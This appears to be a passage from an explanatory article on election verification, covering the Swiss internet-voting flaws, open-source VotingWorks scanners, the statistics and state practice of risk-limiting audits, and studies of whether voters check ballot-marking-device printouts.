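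Swiss Post confirmed the flaw but said that an attacker would need control of its computers and help from insiders to exploit it. That was true, but the proof was meant to let people check the result without trusting those insiders. Swiss Post also acknowledged that someone had identified the flaw in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. That discovery came from private review, and it took the pressure created by publication to get the flaw fixed.

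New South Wales, Australia, also used Scytl software, and its electoral commission found that the software had the same flaw. The commission had to arrange a correction less than two weeks before a state election. It might not have known about the flaw if Switzerland had not required publication of the source code.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague soon found another flaw in the new version that could have let an insider turn valid votes into meaningless ones while the proof still passed. A third flaw affected the version already in use and weakened the check meant to assure voters that the system had recorded their choices correctly. On March 29 Swiss Post suspended the system, so the four cantons could not use it in the May vote. The authorities found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

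In June the federal government dropped its plan to make internet voting a regular way to vote, and in July Swiss Post withdrew the old system. Swiss Post bought the rights to Scytl's code in 2020 and did the redesign itself. From 2021 it published the new code and documents in stages, with fewer restrictions and a permanent reward program. The government also hired outside experts, including Haines, Pereira and Teague, to examine the system.

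Three cantons, Basel-Stadt, St. Gallen and Thurgau, began using the new system in June 2023, and Graubünden followed in 2024. Federal rules still treat internet voting as a trial and limit it to 30 percent of a canton's voters and 10 percent of voters nationally. In March 2026 Basel-Stadt could not decrypt about 2,000 electronic votes because the USB sticks holding the keys did not work. Reading the published code would not have prevented this kind of failure. Basel-Stadt suspended its trial for the rest of the year, but the other cantons were not affected.

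The Swiss case only partly supports the idea that more readers find more mistakes. Thousands of people looked, but the important discoveries came from about five specialists. Publication worked because it gave those specialists access without anyone having to choose them, and because the government was willing to stop using the system when they reported problems.

### VotingWorks

Adida started VotingWorks in late 2018, after following STAR-Vote's progress. Its machines first counted votes in Mississippi in 2019. The scanners count hand-marked paper ballots, and VotingWorks publishes all its code on the code-sharing website GitHub.

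New Hampshire tried voting machines that use open-source software on November 8, 2022, in the towns of Ashland, Newington and Woodstock. About 3,000 voters were due to use them, and the state planned a public hand count of the same ballots in Concord, according to Slashdot's *New Hampshire Set To Pilot Voting Machines That Use Open-Source Software*. NHPR (2022) reported that David Scanlan, the secretary of state, said afterward that the software had counted well but the machines needed more work.

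By March 2025, VotingWorks had contracts with five Mississippi counties and with at least 40 towns and two cities in New Hampshire, Votebeat reported. Adida expected about a quarter of New Hampshire's voters to use the machines that year. New Hampshire's approval depended on federal certification by the end of 2026. VotingWorks obtained it three months before the deadline, and its system was the first open-source one to be certified. Both states used the machines in 2026, but well under 1 percent of American voters vote on them. Election offices in more states use the company's separate audit software, which had reached ten states by early 2024.

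### Does open code win people over?

After seven years of making the machines, Adida (2025) concluded in *Building a Voting Machine Everyone Can Trust* that security practices were necessary for trust but "very far from sufficient," which he called one of the surprising lessons of the work. He had already given Mestel some of his reasons. He accepted that open code would not convert committed election deniers, partly because people's trust depends heavily on whether their candidate won. Vendors who answered false stories about the 2020 election by saying that their machines had been tested were, in effect, asking people to trust them. Adida wanted instead to be able to ask an accuser which lines of code were dishonest. He hoped to persuade the "middle 80 percent," people who hear the rumors but haven't made up their minds, and who may find it reassuring that the code is public even if they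 never read it.

Some anecdotes suggest that publishing the code increases trust. Tim Cahill, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire, preferred hand counting but said he would choose VotingWorks over the other vendors. Rodney Phillips, the town moderator in Loudon and a retired software engineer, told Votebeat that the public code "won over some detractors" there. At the 2023 vendor presentations in Concord, 201 people filled out scorecards, and VotingWorks was their most common first choice. But the election officials among them clearly preferred Dominion, and one town clerk said that average voters don't care about open source. People who spend a day comparing ballot scanners are not average voters, so the scorecards are weak evidence of public opinion. None of this evidence compares voters' trust before and after a town adopted open-source machines.

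On October 19, 2026, New Hampshire's Ballot Law Commission held a hearing on claims that voting machines had emitted suspicious radio signals during the September primary. Critics called each machine a "black box," even those from VotingWorks, whose code anyone could read. VotingWorks and LHS, which supplies the state's other machines, replied that the machines do not connect to the internet, and officials said there was no evidence for the claims, according to WZID's *Ballot Law Commission weighs concerns over New Hampshire’s voting machines* (2026). Ten legislators still asked for more security measures, and Scanlan's office answered on October 28 that the machines were offline and well vetted, as Brooks (2026) reported in *Ballot-counting machines aren’t online, state says*.

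Adida's question about dishonest lines of code does not address this complaint, because a hidden radio would not appear in the code. Al Brandano of the New Hampshire Election Integrity Project told the commission that letting town officials look inside the machines would settle the matter. An inspection might well settle the question of radios, but it would not show which program was running. New Hampshire can settle that doubt by recounting its paper ballots by hand.

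## How can a sample of paper ballots confirm the winner?

A full hand count would settle most doubts about the machines, but in a large state it would mean handling millions of ballots. Officials can often confirm the winner from a few hundred ballots if they draw them at random and keep drawing until the evidence is strong. These checks are now called risk-limiting audits, and Philip Stark published the first method for them in 2008.

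The risk limit, written α in the formulas below, is the largest chance that an audit will let the announced outcome stand if that outcome is wrong. A 5 percent limit does not mean that the announced winner has a 5 percent chance of having lost. The right winner is the one a perfect hand count of the paper ballots would show, so the audit assumes the paper is accurate. It checks only who won, not the exact totals.

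Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, describe a crude procedure that would meet a risk limit of 5 percent. Officials could spin a wheel that orders a full hand count 95 percent of the time. A wrong reported winner would stand only 5 percent of the time, but nearly every election would end in a full hand count. Better methods are designed to give the same guarantee with much less work when the reported winner is right.

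### The steps of an audit

To check the reported winner, officials first make an inventory of the paper ballots, called a ballot manifest, which lists every batch and the number of ballots in it. They should count the ballots without relying on the voting machines, because a machine that misreports votes might also misreport how many ballots it scanned. A ballot missing from the inventory can't be drawn for the sample. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) note in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that errors in batch sizes about as large as the margin can void the audit's guarantee. In a race decided by 1 percent, an inventory that is off by 1 percent may be too inaccurate.

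Officials then commit to the machine results before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will check. Otherwise a cheat could correct the results for those ballots and leave the rest false. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* explains that if the state published the machine total for each batch in advance, critics might suspect that the hand counters had a "number to hit." So in December 2022 the state published only a hash of the file of totals before the hand count. It later released the file so that anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the totals.

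Next, Colorado officials roll a ten-sided die 20 times in public to produce a number called the seed. In November 2025 the seed was 54023377576816319259 (Colorado Secretary of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). Georgia holds a similar ceremony. In May 2026, twenty participants each rolled one die at a public event (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026).

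A computer program turns the seed into a list of ballots. Typically, it joins the seed to the number 1, hashes the result, and converts the hash into a place in the inventory, such as the 73rd ballot in batch 112. It then does the same with 2, 3 and so on. Nobody can predict the list before the dice are rolled, but anyone can reproduce it by running the program with the same seed and inventory.

Auditors fetch these ballots and read them by eye, often in bipartisan teams. Boulder County's *Official Results for the 2025 Coordinated Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025) describes an audit board with six Republican and six Democratic representatives.

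After each ballot, or each round of ballots, the auditors calculate whether the evidence for Adams is strong enough to stop the audit. If it isn't, they draw more ballots. If it never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count should decide the winner. An unlucky sample can lengthen the audit but can't overturn a correct result, because only a full hand count can replace the reported winner.

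### When can the auditors stop?

The simplest method is ballot polling, which resembles an opinion poll of the ballots. Auditors only need to know which candidate each sampled ballot favors, not how the machine read it. The best-known rule for deciding when to stop sampling in this method is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012. It adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

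The auditors keep a running number that starts at 1. Let *s* be Adams's reported share of the vote in a two-candidate race. Each ballot for Adams multiplies the number by 2*s*, and each ballot for Baker multiplies it by 2(1 − *s*). The auditors stop when the number reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5 percent.

Each multiplier compares how likely a ballot is under the reported result with how likely it is under a tie. If the reported result is right, a randomly drawn ballot is for Adams with probability *s*. If the race was a tie, the probability is ½. A ballot for Adams is therefore *s* ÷ ½ = 2*s* times as likely under the reported result as under a tie, and a ballot for Baker is (1 − *s*) ÷ ½ = 2(1 − *s*) times as likely. The running number is the product of these multipliers, so it measures how many times as likely the whole sample is under the reported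 result as under a tie.

If Adams reportedly won 55 to 45, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9. Suppose the auditors draw 600 ballots and find 330 for Adams and 270 for Baker, matching the report. The running number is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, so they can stop. If the 600 ballots had split evenly, the number would be about 0.05 and they would have to continue.

A betting game shows why a target of 20 gives a risk limit of 5 percent. Suppose the race was really a tie, and a gambler who starts with $1 stakes all her money on each ballot. Her money grows by a tenth when the ballot is for Adams and shrinks by a tenth when it is for Baker. Both are equally likely, so on average she neither gains nor loses. (For any *s*, the average of 2*s* and 2(1 − *s*) is 1.) Now suppose 1,000 people play separate games and quit if they reach $20. Together they start with $1,000, and on average they will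 still have $1,000 at the end. So on average no more than 50 of them, or 5 percent, can reach $20.

If Baker won, Baker ballots are more common than Adams ballots and the game is worse than fair, so the chance of reaching 20 is even smaller. The limit also holds however long the game lasts, so auditors can check the number after every ballot. They couldn't do this with an ordinary significance test, because someone who keeps testing until a result looks good will eventually get one by chance.

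The expected sample size depends on how fast the number grows. If the report is right, each ballot adds on average *s* ln(2*s*) + (1 − *s*) ln(2(1 − *s*)) to the number's logarithm, or about 0.00501 for a 55–45 result. At that rate, the logarithm reaches its target of ln 20, about 2.996, after about 598 ballots. The last ballot usually takes the number slightly past the target, which raises the expected sample to about 608.

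For a 51–49 result, the average gain per ballot is only 0.0002, and the expected sample is about 15,000 ballots. In a close race, the gain per ballot is roughly half the square of the margin, so a margin one-fifth as large requires about 25 times as many ballots.

These formulas do not include the total number of ballots. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that James Talarico won the Texas Senate race in November 2026 by 12 percentage points, or about 1.19 million votes. At a 5 percent risk limit, BRAVO would need on average about 420 of the nearly 10 million ballots to confirm that result. It would need just as many for a county race with a 12-point margin, provided the county had many more than 420 ballots.

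### Checking each ballot against its record

Ballot polling is inefficient in close races because each ballot provides so little evidence. If a reported 51–49 result is correct, 49 percent of ballots should still be for Baker, the losing candidate, so auditors learn almost nothing from finding one.

A ballot comparison audit gets much more information from each ballot, but it requires a voting system that saves a separate electronic record of how it read each one. Auditors pick records at random, find the matching ballots, and check whether a person reads them the same way. If the machine recorded a vote for Baker as a vote for Adams, the comparison reveals the error.

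Suppose Adams reportedly won by 10 percent of the ballots but really lost or tied. One wrong record can change the margin by at most two votes, by taking one from Baker and giving it to Adams, so at least 5 percent of the records must be wrong. The chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots all match their records is then at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 59 ballots. For a 51–49 result, at least 1 percent of the records must be wrong, and it takes 299 matching ballots to bring the chance below 5 percent.

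With this simple calculation, one ballot recorded for the wrong candidate would force a full hand count. Auditors commonly use a slightly more cautious formula that lets them continue after an error. If every record matches, it requires about 61 ballots for a 55–45 result and 310 for 51–49. In the 55–45 race, finding one Baker ballot recorded for Adams would raise the total to about 128.

The table gives the number of ballots each method needs at a 5 percent risk limit when the reported result is right.

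| Reported result | Ballot polling (average) | Ballot comparison (no errors found) |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 153 | 30 |
| 55–45 | 608 | 61 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | 310 |
| 50.5–49.5 | about 60,000 | 621 |

The sample needed for a comparison audit is inversely proportional to the margin, while the sample needed for a ballot-polling audit is inversely proportional to the margin squared. Comparison audits therefore have their largest advantage in close races, where losers are most likely to demand proof.

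Finding the paper ballot that matches a scanner's record can be difficult. An election office that scans mailed ballots can keep them in order, so that the 73rd record belongs to the 73rd sheet. A polling-place scanner drops ballots into a bin where they mix, and its records also come out in random order. The mixing protects ballot secrecy, but auditors may have to search a whole batch to find one ballot.

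A third method, batch comparison, avoids the search. Auditors draw whole batches, count them by hand, and compare the totals with the machine's totals for the same batches. They need no record of individual ballots, but they have to read far more paper. For a race in Connecticut with a 1 percent margin, Fuller and colleagues cite estimates of more than 500,000 ballots for batch comparison and about 1,200 for ballot comparison. (The second figure is about twice the one in the table, probably because it allows for some errors.)

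In a very close race, officials may do better to count every ballot than to take a sample. In Georgia's 2020 machine count, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 0.3 percent. BRAVO would have required roughly 670,000 ballots at a 5 percent risk limit, or about 16 from each of the state's 41,881 batches. Teams in all 159 counties instead sorted and counted just over 5 million ballots by hand, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). The full count confirmed Biden's win.

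### Colorado and Georgia

Colorado was the first state to require risk-limiting audits. The legislature passed the law in 2009, but development delays pushed the first audit to November 2017, according to The Journal's *Colorado's ballot machines tallied votes accurately, postelection audit finds*. The state's risk limit is about 3 percent. Officials say no audit has led to a full recount. Auditors fairly often find small discrepancies, usually because someone made a mistake during the audit, and the state investigates and publishes each one.

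Colorado's counties check individual ballots. Clerks examine more ballots in close races and fewer in lopsided ones, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado's county clerks wrap up third risk-limiting audit* (2018). The state has now held these audits for nine years. Counties completed the audit of the June 2026 primary on July 15, and the state said it had confirmed that the count was accurate, according to the press release in Yellow Scene Magazine's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026).

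On November 19, 2026, Colorado Secretary of State Jena Griswold announced that the audit of the midterm election had found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). Small discrepancies are common, so this may mean only that the audit found none that mattered.

Georgia uses batch comparison, and it expanded its audits in 2026. State law had required an audit of the race at the top of the ballot and one other race. A special session of the legislature added races for Congress and several statewide offices, and capped the risk limit at 6 percent for 2026 and 5 percent from 2028, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*.

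The first general election under the new law produced the largest risk-limiting audit in Georgia's history. On November 12, randomly chosen state employees rolled the dice for the audit, WSB-TV reported. Over the following week, counties checked six statewide contests and all 14 U.S. House contests with a 5 percent risk limit. They hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), which drew on the state's announcement. Because auditors checked some ballots for more than one contest, they made 1,539,171 checks. The hand count matched the machines in 99.98 percent of them, leaving roughly 300 mismatches.

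A million ballots is a large sample for a method valued for needing only a small one. The number is high partly because Georgia counts whole batches, which averaged 1,750 ballots in this audit. Each U.S. House race also needs its own sample, and a race in one district takes about as many ballots as a statewide race with the same margin.

The agreement rate is good evidence that the scanners read the paper accurately, and it is in line with Minnesota's 2008 Senate recount, in which scanners and hand counters agreed on 99.99 percent of votes, as Appel and Stark reported. But a high agreement rate does not by itself confirm a winner, because auditors still have to compare the errors with the margin in each contest. A mismatch rate of 0.02 percent is harmless in a race decided by 2 percent, but it could matter in one decided by a few dozen votes.

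Georgia's statute doesn't specify whether audit results are binding. In a true risk-limiting audit, a full hand count replaces the reported result if it shows a different winner. Georgia's 2020 hand count did not replace the official totals. If an audit there showed that the reported winner had lost, the correction might depend on a recount or a court.

### Audits of a fixed percentage

Most states require a simpler check. As of August 2026, 36 states required traditional audits and only seven required risk-limiting audits, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-Election Audits*. In 2020, Appel and Stark listed four states that required risk-limiting audits. Some sources, including Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits*, give a figure of 16, but they count all states that conduct these audits, whether or not the law requires them. Texas held its first mandatory risk-limiting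 audit in November 2026 after five years of pilots. The federal government sets no standard for audits, according to EAC's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025).

In a traditional audit, officials hand-count a set share or number of precincts or machines, and the amount usually doesn't depend on the margin, according to Justia's *Election Audit Laws*. Suppose a state audits 20 of its 1,000 equal-sized precincts, or 2 percent. Baker really won by 1 percent, but faulty software moved a fifth of the votes from Baker to Adams in 30 precincts, enough to make Adams the reported winner. The audit has about a 54 percent chance of including none of those 30 precincts and missing the problem.

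In a landslide, the same audit would be far larger than necessary. If the state had 5 million ballots, officials would read 100,000 to confirm a result that a few hundred could confirm.

Audits also differ in how they respond to errors. In a risk-limiting audit, errors automatically lead to a larger sample and, if necessary, a full count. Appel and Stark write that most audits required by law give no assurance of detecting a wrong outcome, let alone correcting it. Some officials reply that these audits are meant to check whether the machines worked properly. Appel and Stark answer that machines never work perfectly, and that the important question is whether they worked well enough to identify the real winner.

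Fixed-percentage audits can still be useful because they can turn up a badly programmed scanner even in a race that wasn't close, whereas a risk-limiting audit might stop before checking that machine's ballots. A state could reasonably do both. Nevada's law calls for a 2 percent audit alongside its risk-limiting one, though according to CTVotersCount's *New report faults post election audits in swing states*, there is no evidence that the state carried out the 2 percent audit.

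CTVotersCount also relays the criticism that Georgia, Nevada and Pennsylvania call their audits "risk-limiting" when they do not meet the definition. Pennsylvania agreed in a court settlement to conduct risk-limiting audits of every contest, but in 2024 it audited only the race for state treasurer. That audit could not confirm who won the other contests, because a programming error can affect one contest on a ballot without affecting the rest. Georgia's expansion of its audits in 2026 addresses part of this criticism.

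### Cheaper inventories and a reversed search

Statisticians have spent years reducing the number of ballots that auditors must read. But making the inventory of ballots can take much longer than reading the sample, because a careful inventory may require people to handle every ballot in the state. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the inventory takes 95 to 99 percent of the total audit time in large states when the margin of victory is moderate. Their 2026 paper proposes a way to shorten the inventory and a new way to choose ballots.

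The machines' exact counts of the sheets in each batch are usually right but might be false, so the first proposal starts by checking them against a rough inventory that officials can trust. Officials weigh or measure the stacks of paper to estimate each batch to within, say, 10 percent, and reject any machine count outside that range. They then draw some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to be drawn, and count the sheets in those batches by hand.

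If the machine counts for these batches are accurate, probably only a small share of all ballots is in batches with badly wrong counts. The researchers include the small chance that this is false in the audit's risk limit, so auditors have to read a few more ballots, but they no longer need to count every sheet in the state. In the researchers' model of a California race with a 3 percent margin, this approach cuts the total audit time by a factor of about 438 for ballot comparison and about 27 for ballot polling.

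The second proposal deals with ballots that get mixed up in a polling-place scanner. Many modern scanners can print a random identifying number on each ballot as the voter casts it. A normal comparison audit starts with an electronic record and searches for the ballot with the same number. Fuller and colleagues instead have an auditor take a random ballot from a batch, for example by cutting the stack several times like a deck of cards, and then quickly look up its number on the computer.

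Reversing the search creates a new risk. If several ballots carry the same number, they can all match a single electronic record, while other records match no ballot. Those unmatched records could contain false votes, and an auditor who starts from the paper would never find them. The auditors therefore also check the sample for repeated or missing numbers.

This check needs only a fairly small sample, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The sample needed grows with the square root of the number of ballots, so an election four times as large needs about twice the sample. In a statewide race in Connecticut with a 1 percent margin, the method would require 55 percent fewer ballots than the best polling methods. In a typical congressional district with a margin between 0.5 and 1 percent, it would require over 77 percent fewer.

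These savings come from mathematical models and simulations, and an election office with tired staff and jammed printers may not achieve all of them. The direct method also needs scanners that print identifying numbers. But cost is one of the main practical obstacles to these audits, so cheaper inventories could make them feasible in places that now check a fixed percentage.

### Officials who audit themselves

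Clive Griffiths, a former company auditor, objects in *Auditing the Audits* (2026), written for the advocacy group Election Truth Alliance, that election officials mostly check their own work. In most of the more than 8,000 American election jurisdictions, the officials who ran the election also vouch for it. Elections have no profession comparable to the outside auditors that publicly traded companies must hire, who are licensed, follow binding standards and rotate between clients. Griffiths adds that when discrepancies appear, officials rarely widen the inquiry or invite an independent review.

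The description is largely accurate. Georgia did hire VotingWorks, which doesn't make the state's voting machines, to conduct its 2026 audit, but VotingWorks was working for the office whose election it was checking.

Defenders of risk-limiting audits reply that the public doesn't have to trust the auditor, because observers can repeat the calculation. Fuller and colleagues say that designers usually intend these audits to let outside observers verify the outcome too. Someone who doubts an audit in Georgia can watch the dice rolls that generate the seed, run the seed through the selection program, and check that the county pulled the right batches. Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit* (2026) invited the public to watch the hand count in November. State law requires counties to count in public view and publish the details within 48 hours.

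After the May 2026 primary, Georgia also posted the inventories and machine totals for every batch in the state, including unaudited ones, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). A skeptic could check the posted data against a hash that Raffensperger had put online when the audit began. Colorado publishes the source code of its audit software, so outsiders can run it or write their own version. BRAVO's arithmetic is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet.

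When anyone can reproduce the selection of ballots, an election audit has an advantage over a corporate one. Enron had outside auditors, but its shareholders could not redo the audit because the company's records were private. Outside reviews can also go wrong in elections. The Movement Advancement Project describes reviews in 2020 and 2021, in Arizona and elsewhere, in which partisan officials hired unqualified outsiders who compromised ballots and machines. A reproducible selection protects against a biased auditor better than the auditor's credentials do.

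A person at home can reproduce the list of sampled ballots and the final calculation, but can't check that the ballots were read correctly. That requires an observer in the room, close enough to see the marks, and a statewide audit takes place in many rooms at once. A single doubtful voter can't watch them all, though political parties can organize enough observers to do so.

Griffiths's complaint about officials who don't widen the inquiry applies less to a proper risk-limiting audit, because the stopping rule specifies when to draw more ballots. It applies more where the law doesn't specify the last step, as in Georgia. An observer who repeats the calculation still can't confirm that the inventory was complete or that the boxes still held the ballots the voters had cast.

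## What if the paper record is wrong?

A risk-limiting audit is reliable only if the paper it checks is accurate. If a ballot-marking device printed Baker's name after the voter touched Adams's, or someone swapped ballots in storage, even a full hand count could confirm the wrong winner. Appel and Stark call an audit of such paper "security theater." They add that it could do harm, because a full count of misprinted or swapped ballots might replace a correct result with a wrong one.

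People who mark ballots by hand make mistakes too, but they mark the paper directly, without software. With a ballot-marking device, only the voter can tell whether the printout is right. Several researchers have studied how well voters check it.

### Do voters notice a wrong printout?

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues ran a mock polling place at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019. They bought used touchscreen machines on eBay, converted them into ballot-marking devices and programmed them to print one race on every ballot differently from what the voter had chosen. The 241 participants voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot and thought they were testing how easy a new machine was to use.

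Of the 91 participants who got no prompting, 40 percent looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and only 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. The researchers tried six kinds of prompting on the others.

| Prompt | Participants | Share who told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| Reminder before voting | 30 | 6.7% |
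| Statement after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| Question after printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 12.9% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus the statement | 13 | 38.5% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 85.7% |

The sign probably failed because people didn't see it. An observer judged that 11 of the 30 participants never noticed it. The last result is impressive, but it comes from 18 of 21 people. The researchers had also picked the candidates on the list at random, so participants may have checked carefully because they were following instructions about unfamiliar names. Voters who bring their own list might do as well, but the experiment did not test that.

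Voters might miss errors on a printed ballot because they don't check it or because they overlook the errors when they do. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured the two separately in a mock election with 108 people in Houston. Of the 25 who examined the printout, 19 caught at least one altered vote. The researchers had altered 40 percent of the votes on some ballots, which made the task easier. Repeated reminders raised the share of voters who examined the printout from 2 percent to 44 percent.

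In a follow-up study, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum, Byrne and colleagues told 64 people to search their printouts for errors and let them keep a list of their candidates. The participants missed three of roughly 224 altered contests, so people can find errors very well when checking is their assigned task. Checking a ballot with 40 contests took them almost four minutes on average.

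Voters in real elections spend much less time checking their printouts. In Tennessee in 2018, researchers found that 47 percent of voters did not inspect them, and the rest looked at ballots with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds. Georgia's secretary of state commissioned a larger study on Election Day 2020, in which observers watched more than 4,000 voters in 39 precincts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained the study through a records request and reported that 20 percent of voters didn't check their ballots, 31 percent looked for less than a second, 30 percent for one to five seconds, and 19 percent for longer.

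Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, said the study showed that voters do review their ballots and that the system is accurate. The study can't support the claim about accuracy, because observers timed how long people looked at their ballots but nobody had planted errors to measure how many voters would catch. In Michigan, about one in six of the unprompted participants who looked at the printout reported the error. If Georgians who looked at their ballots did equally well, about 8 percent of all voters would report an error. That estimate may be too high, since the Michigan participants who noticed the error took an average of two minutes between printing and casting their ballots.

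### What officials would hear

Suppose 10,000 people vote on ballot-marking devices, and Baker really beats Adams by 5,080 to 4,920. Bad software prints Adams's name on the ballots of 100 Baker voters. If 6.6 percent of those voters complain, officials let about seven of them correct their ballots. The other 93 ballots stand, so Adams wins by 5,013 to 4,987, and a hand count of every ballot would produce the same totals.

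Seven complaints spread over ten polling places is less than one per place. Voters sometimes touch the wrong name, so officials couldn't tell fraud from slips. Some voters can't tell either. Of the 44 participants in Michigan who wrote on the exit survey that their ballot had changed, five thought they might have caused it themselves. Counting requests for fresh ballots wouldn't help much in this example. If 1 percent of voters normally ask for one, officials would expect 100 requests and could easily get 107 by chance.

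Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues worked out the general case. Let *m* be the reported margin as a share of the vote, and *d* the share of misprinted ballots that voters catch and correct. If misprints just large enough to change the winner fall on voters at random, the share of all voters who complain is about

*m* × *d* ÷ 2(1 − *d*).

With a margin of 0.5 percent, fewer than 1 voter in 5,000 complains if voters correct 6.6 percent of the wrong ballots (*d*). If *d* is 86 percent, about 1 in 67 complains. The complaint rate rises steeply because each corrected ballot adds a complaint and means another ballot must be wrong to change the outcome.

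Officials would still have to decide how many complaints should trigger a rerun. If they rerun an election after a handful of complaints, a few liars can overturn any result. If they wait for 1 percent of voters to complain, voters in a race with a 0.5 percent margin would have to catch more than 80 percent of the misprints.

### Contestable and defensible systems

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, argue that software independence is too weak a standard because it leaves open who must detect an error and what that person can prove. They propose two further tests:

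- A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software fault produces a wrong outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy.
- A voting system is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is right, whatever went wrong with the software.

Hand-marked ballots pass both tests if officials guard them well and audit them. Witnesses can watch a hand count that either confirms the winner the scanner reported or shows that the scanner was wrong.

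According to Appel and colleagues, ballot-marking devices are neither contestable nor defensible. They aren't contestable because a voter who chose Adams but finds Baker on her printout can't prove the error to anyone. The screen usually no longer shows her choice, and a rigged machine could change the screen to match the paper anyway. Filming herself as she votes is illegal in most places. The devices aren't defensible because officials have no record of what voters touched, so they can't disprove a losing candidate's false claim that the machines misprinted votes.

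An investigation might find malicious software, but failing to find any would not prove there had been none. Even if officials became certain that the devices had misprinted ballots, they could not work out who had won and would have to hold the election again.

Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, disagrees that the problem is hopeless and proposes that officials test devices during voting, as in the parallel testing that Georgia tried in 2026, and watch for a rise in spoiled ballots. Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, reply that voters use the devices in too many different ways for testers to cover. Many counties also have too few voters to detect a small rise in spoiled ballots reliably. Appel and colleagues calculate that officials would need about 28,300 votes to tell a normal spoilage rate of 1 percent from a suspicious 1.3 percent,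 with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real problem.

Appel and colleagues concede that enough well-designed testing might make the devices contestable. That would help, because a single proven misprint is much stronger evidence than any number of complaints. But tests that found no fault would not make the system defensible unless officials could convince the public that the tests would have caught one.

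In Georgia's 2020 presidential election, for example, the hand count of 5 million ballots ruled out a scanner error large enough to change the winner, but could not rule out misprints on the touchscreen ballots. Joe Biden won by just under 12,000 votes, so misprints could have changed the winner only if about 6,000 switched votes went uncorrected. At the Michigan rate, that many misprints would have led to more than 400 complaints to poll workers, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no reports of incorrectly printed ballots. The lack of reports makes decisive misprinting unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than a recount of hand-marked ballots, because some voters may have blamed themselves and quietly asked for a new ballot.

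### Arguments for the devices

The strongest case for ballot-marking devices is that some people can't mark a paper ballot with a pen. The devices can enlarge the text, read it aloud or show it in another language. Appel and colleagues want to keep the devices for voters who need them, so the disagreement is over whether other voters should use them too.

Some advocates want all voters to use the same machine because poll workers tend to neglect equipment that few people use, and sometimes don't even set it up. Appel and colleagues agree that this is a serious problem but think officials should fix it by maintaining the machines. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues point out that limited use also protects the outcome, because misprinting can't change the winner if the number of people voting on the devices is less than half the margin of victory. In Maryland, where most people mark ballots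 by hand, 1.8 percent of voters used the devices at the time of the Michigan study.

Limited use does less for disabled voters, whose own ballots could still be wrong. A blind voter needs an independent way to hear what the paper says. *Legibility of Summary-Style Printed Ballots*, a Center for Civic Design study published by the federal standards agency NIST, examined whether text-reading software could provide this and found that current ballots are hard for it to read.

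Another argument is that machines mark ballots more clearly than people do. David Becker, whose organization held the contract for the Georgia study, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that people who vote by hand choose too many candidates or fill in the wrong oval, and that touchscreens prevent this. Scanners in polling places can also catch votes for too many candidates and return the ballot to the voter. Unreadable marks are rare. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate recount, the state board could not determine the voter's intent on about 1 ballot in 10,000.

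Better prompting is the most promising remedy. If voters caught 86 of the 100 misprints in the example above, Baker would still win, but officials would find it hard to ignore 86 complaints. However, *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots* (Chapman, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) found that voters had no strong habit of checking the printouts, although they preferred the devices. Prompting also takes time. In Michigan, participants who received extra instructions took an average of 83 seconds to cast a ballot after printing it, compared with 50 seconds for the others, which could mean longer lines. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues recommended prompts for places that already have the devices, but concluded that hand-marked ballots were the safest choice until someone showed that voters check well in real elections.

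### Votes that people can't read

Where scanners count barcodes or QR codes, even a careful voter can check only the text printed beside them. CDT (2022), a technology policy group, lists a mismatch between the barcode and the text among the ways the devices can fail. Appel and colleagues object that a ballot with both a code and text contains two votes in each contest, and that a state may count the code on election night and the text in a recount. They say states that use barcodes should require by law that audits and recounts rely on the text.

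In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EAC to change its guidelines so that scanners would not count votes from barcodes or QR codes, except where voters with disabilities need them. The order alone could not remove the codes from polling places, because states run elections and decide whether to follow the federal guidelines.

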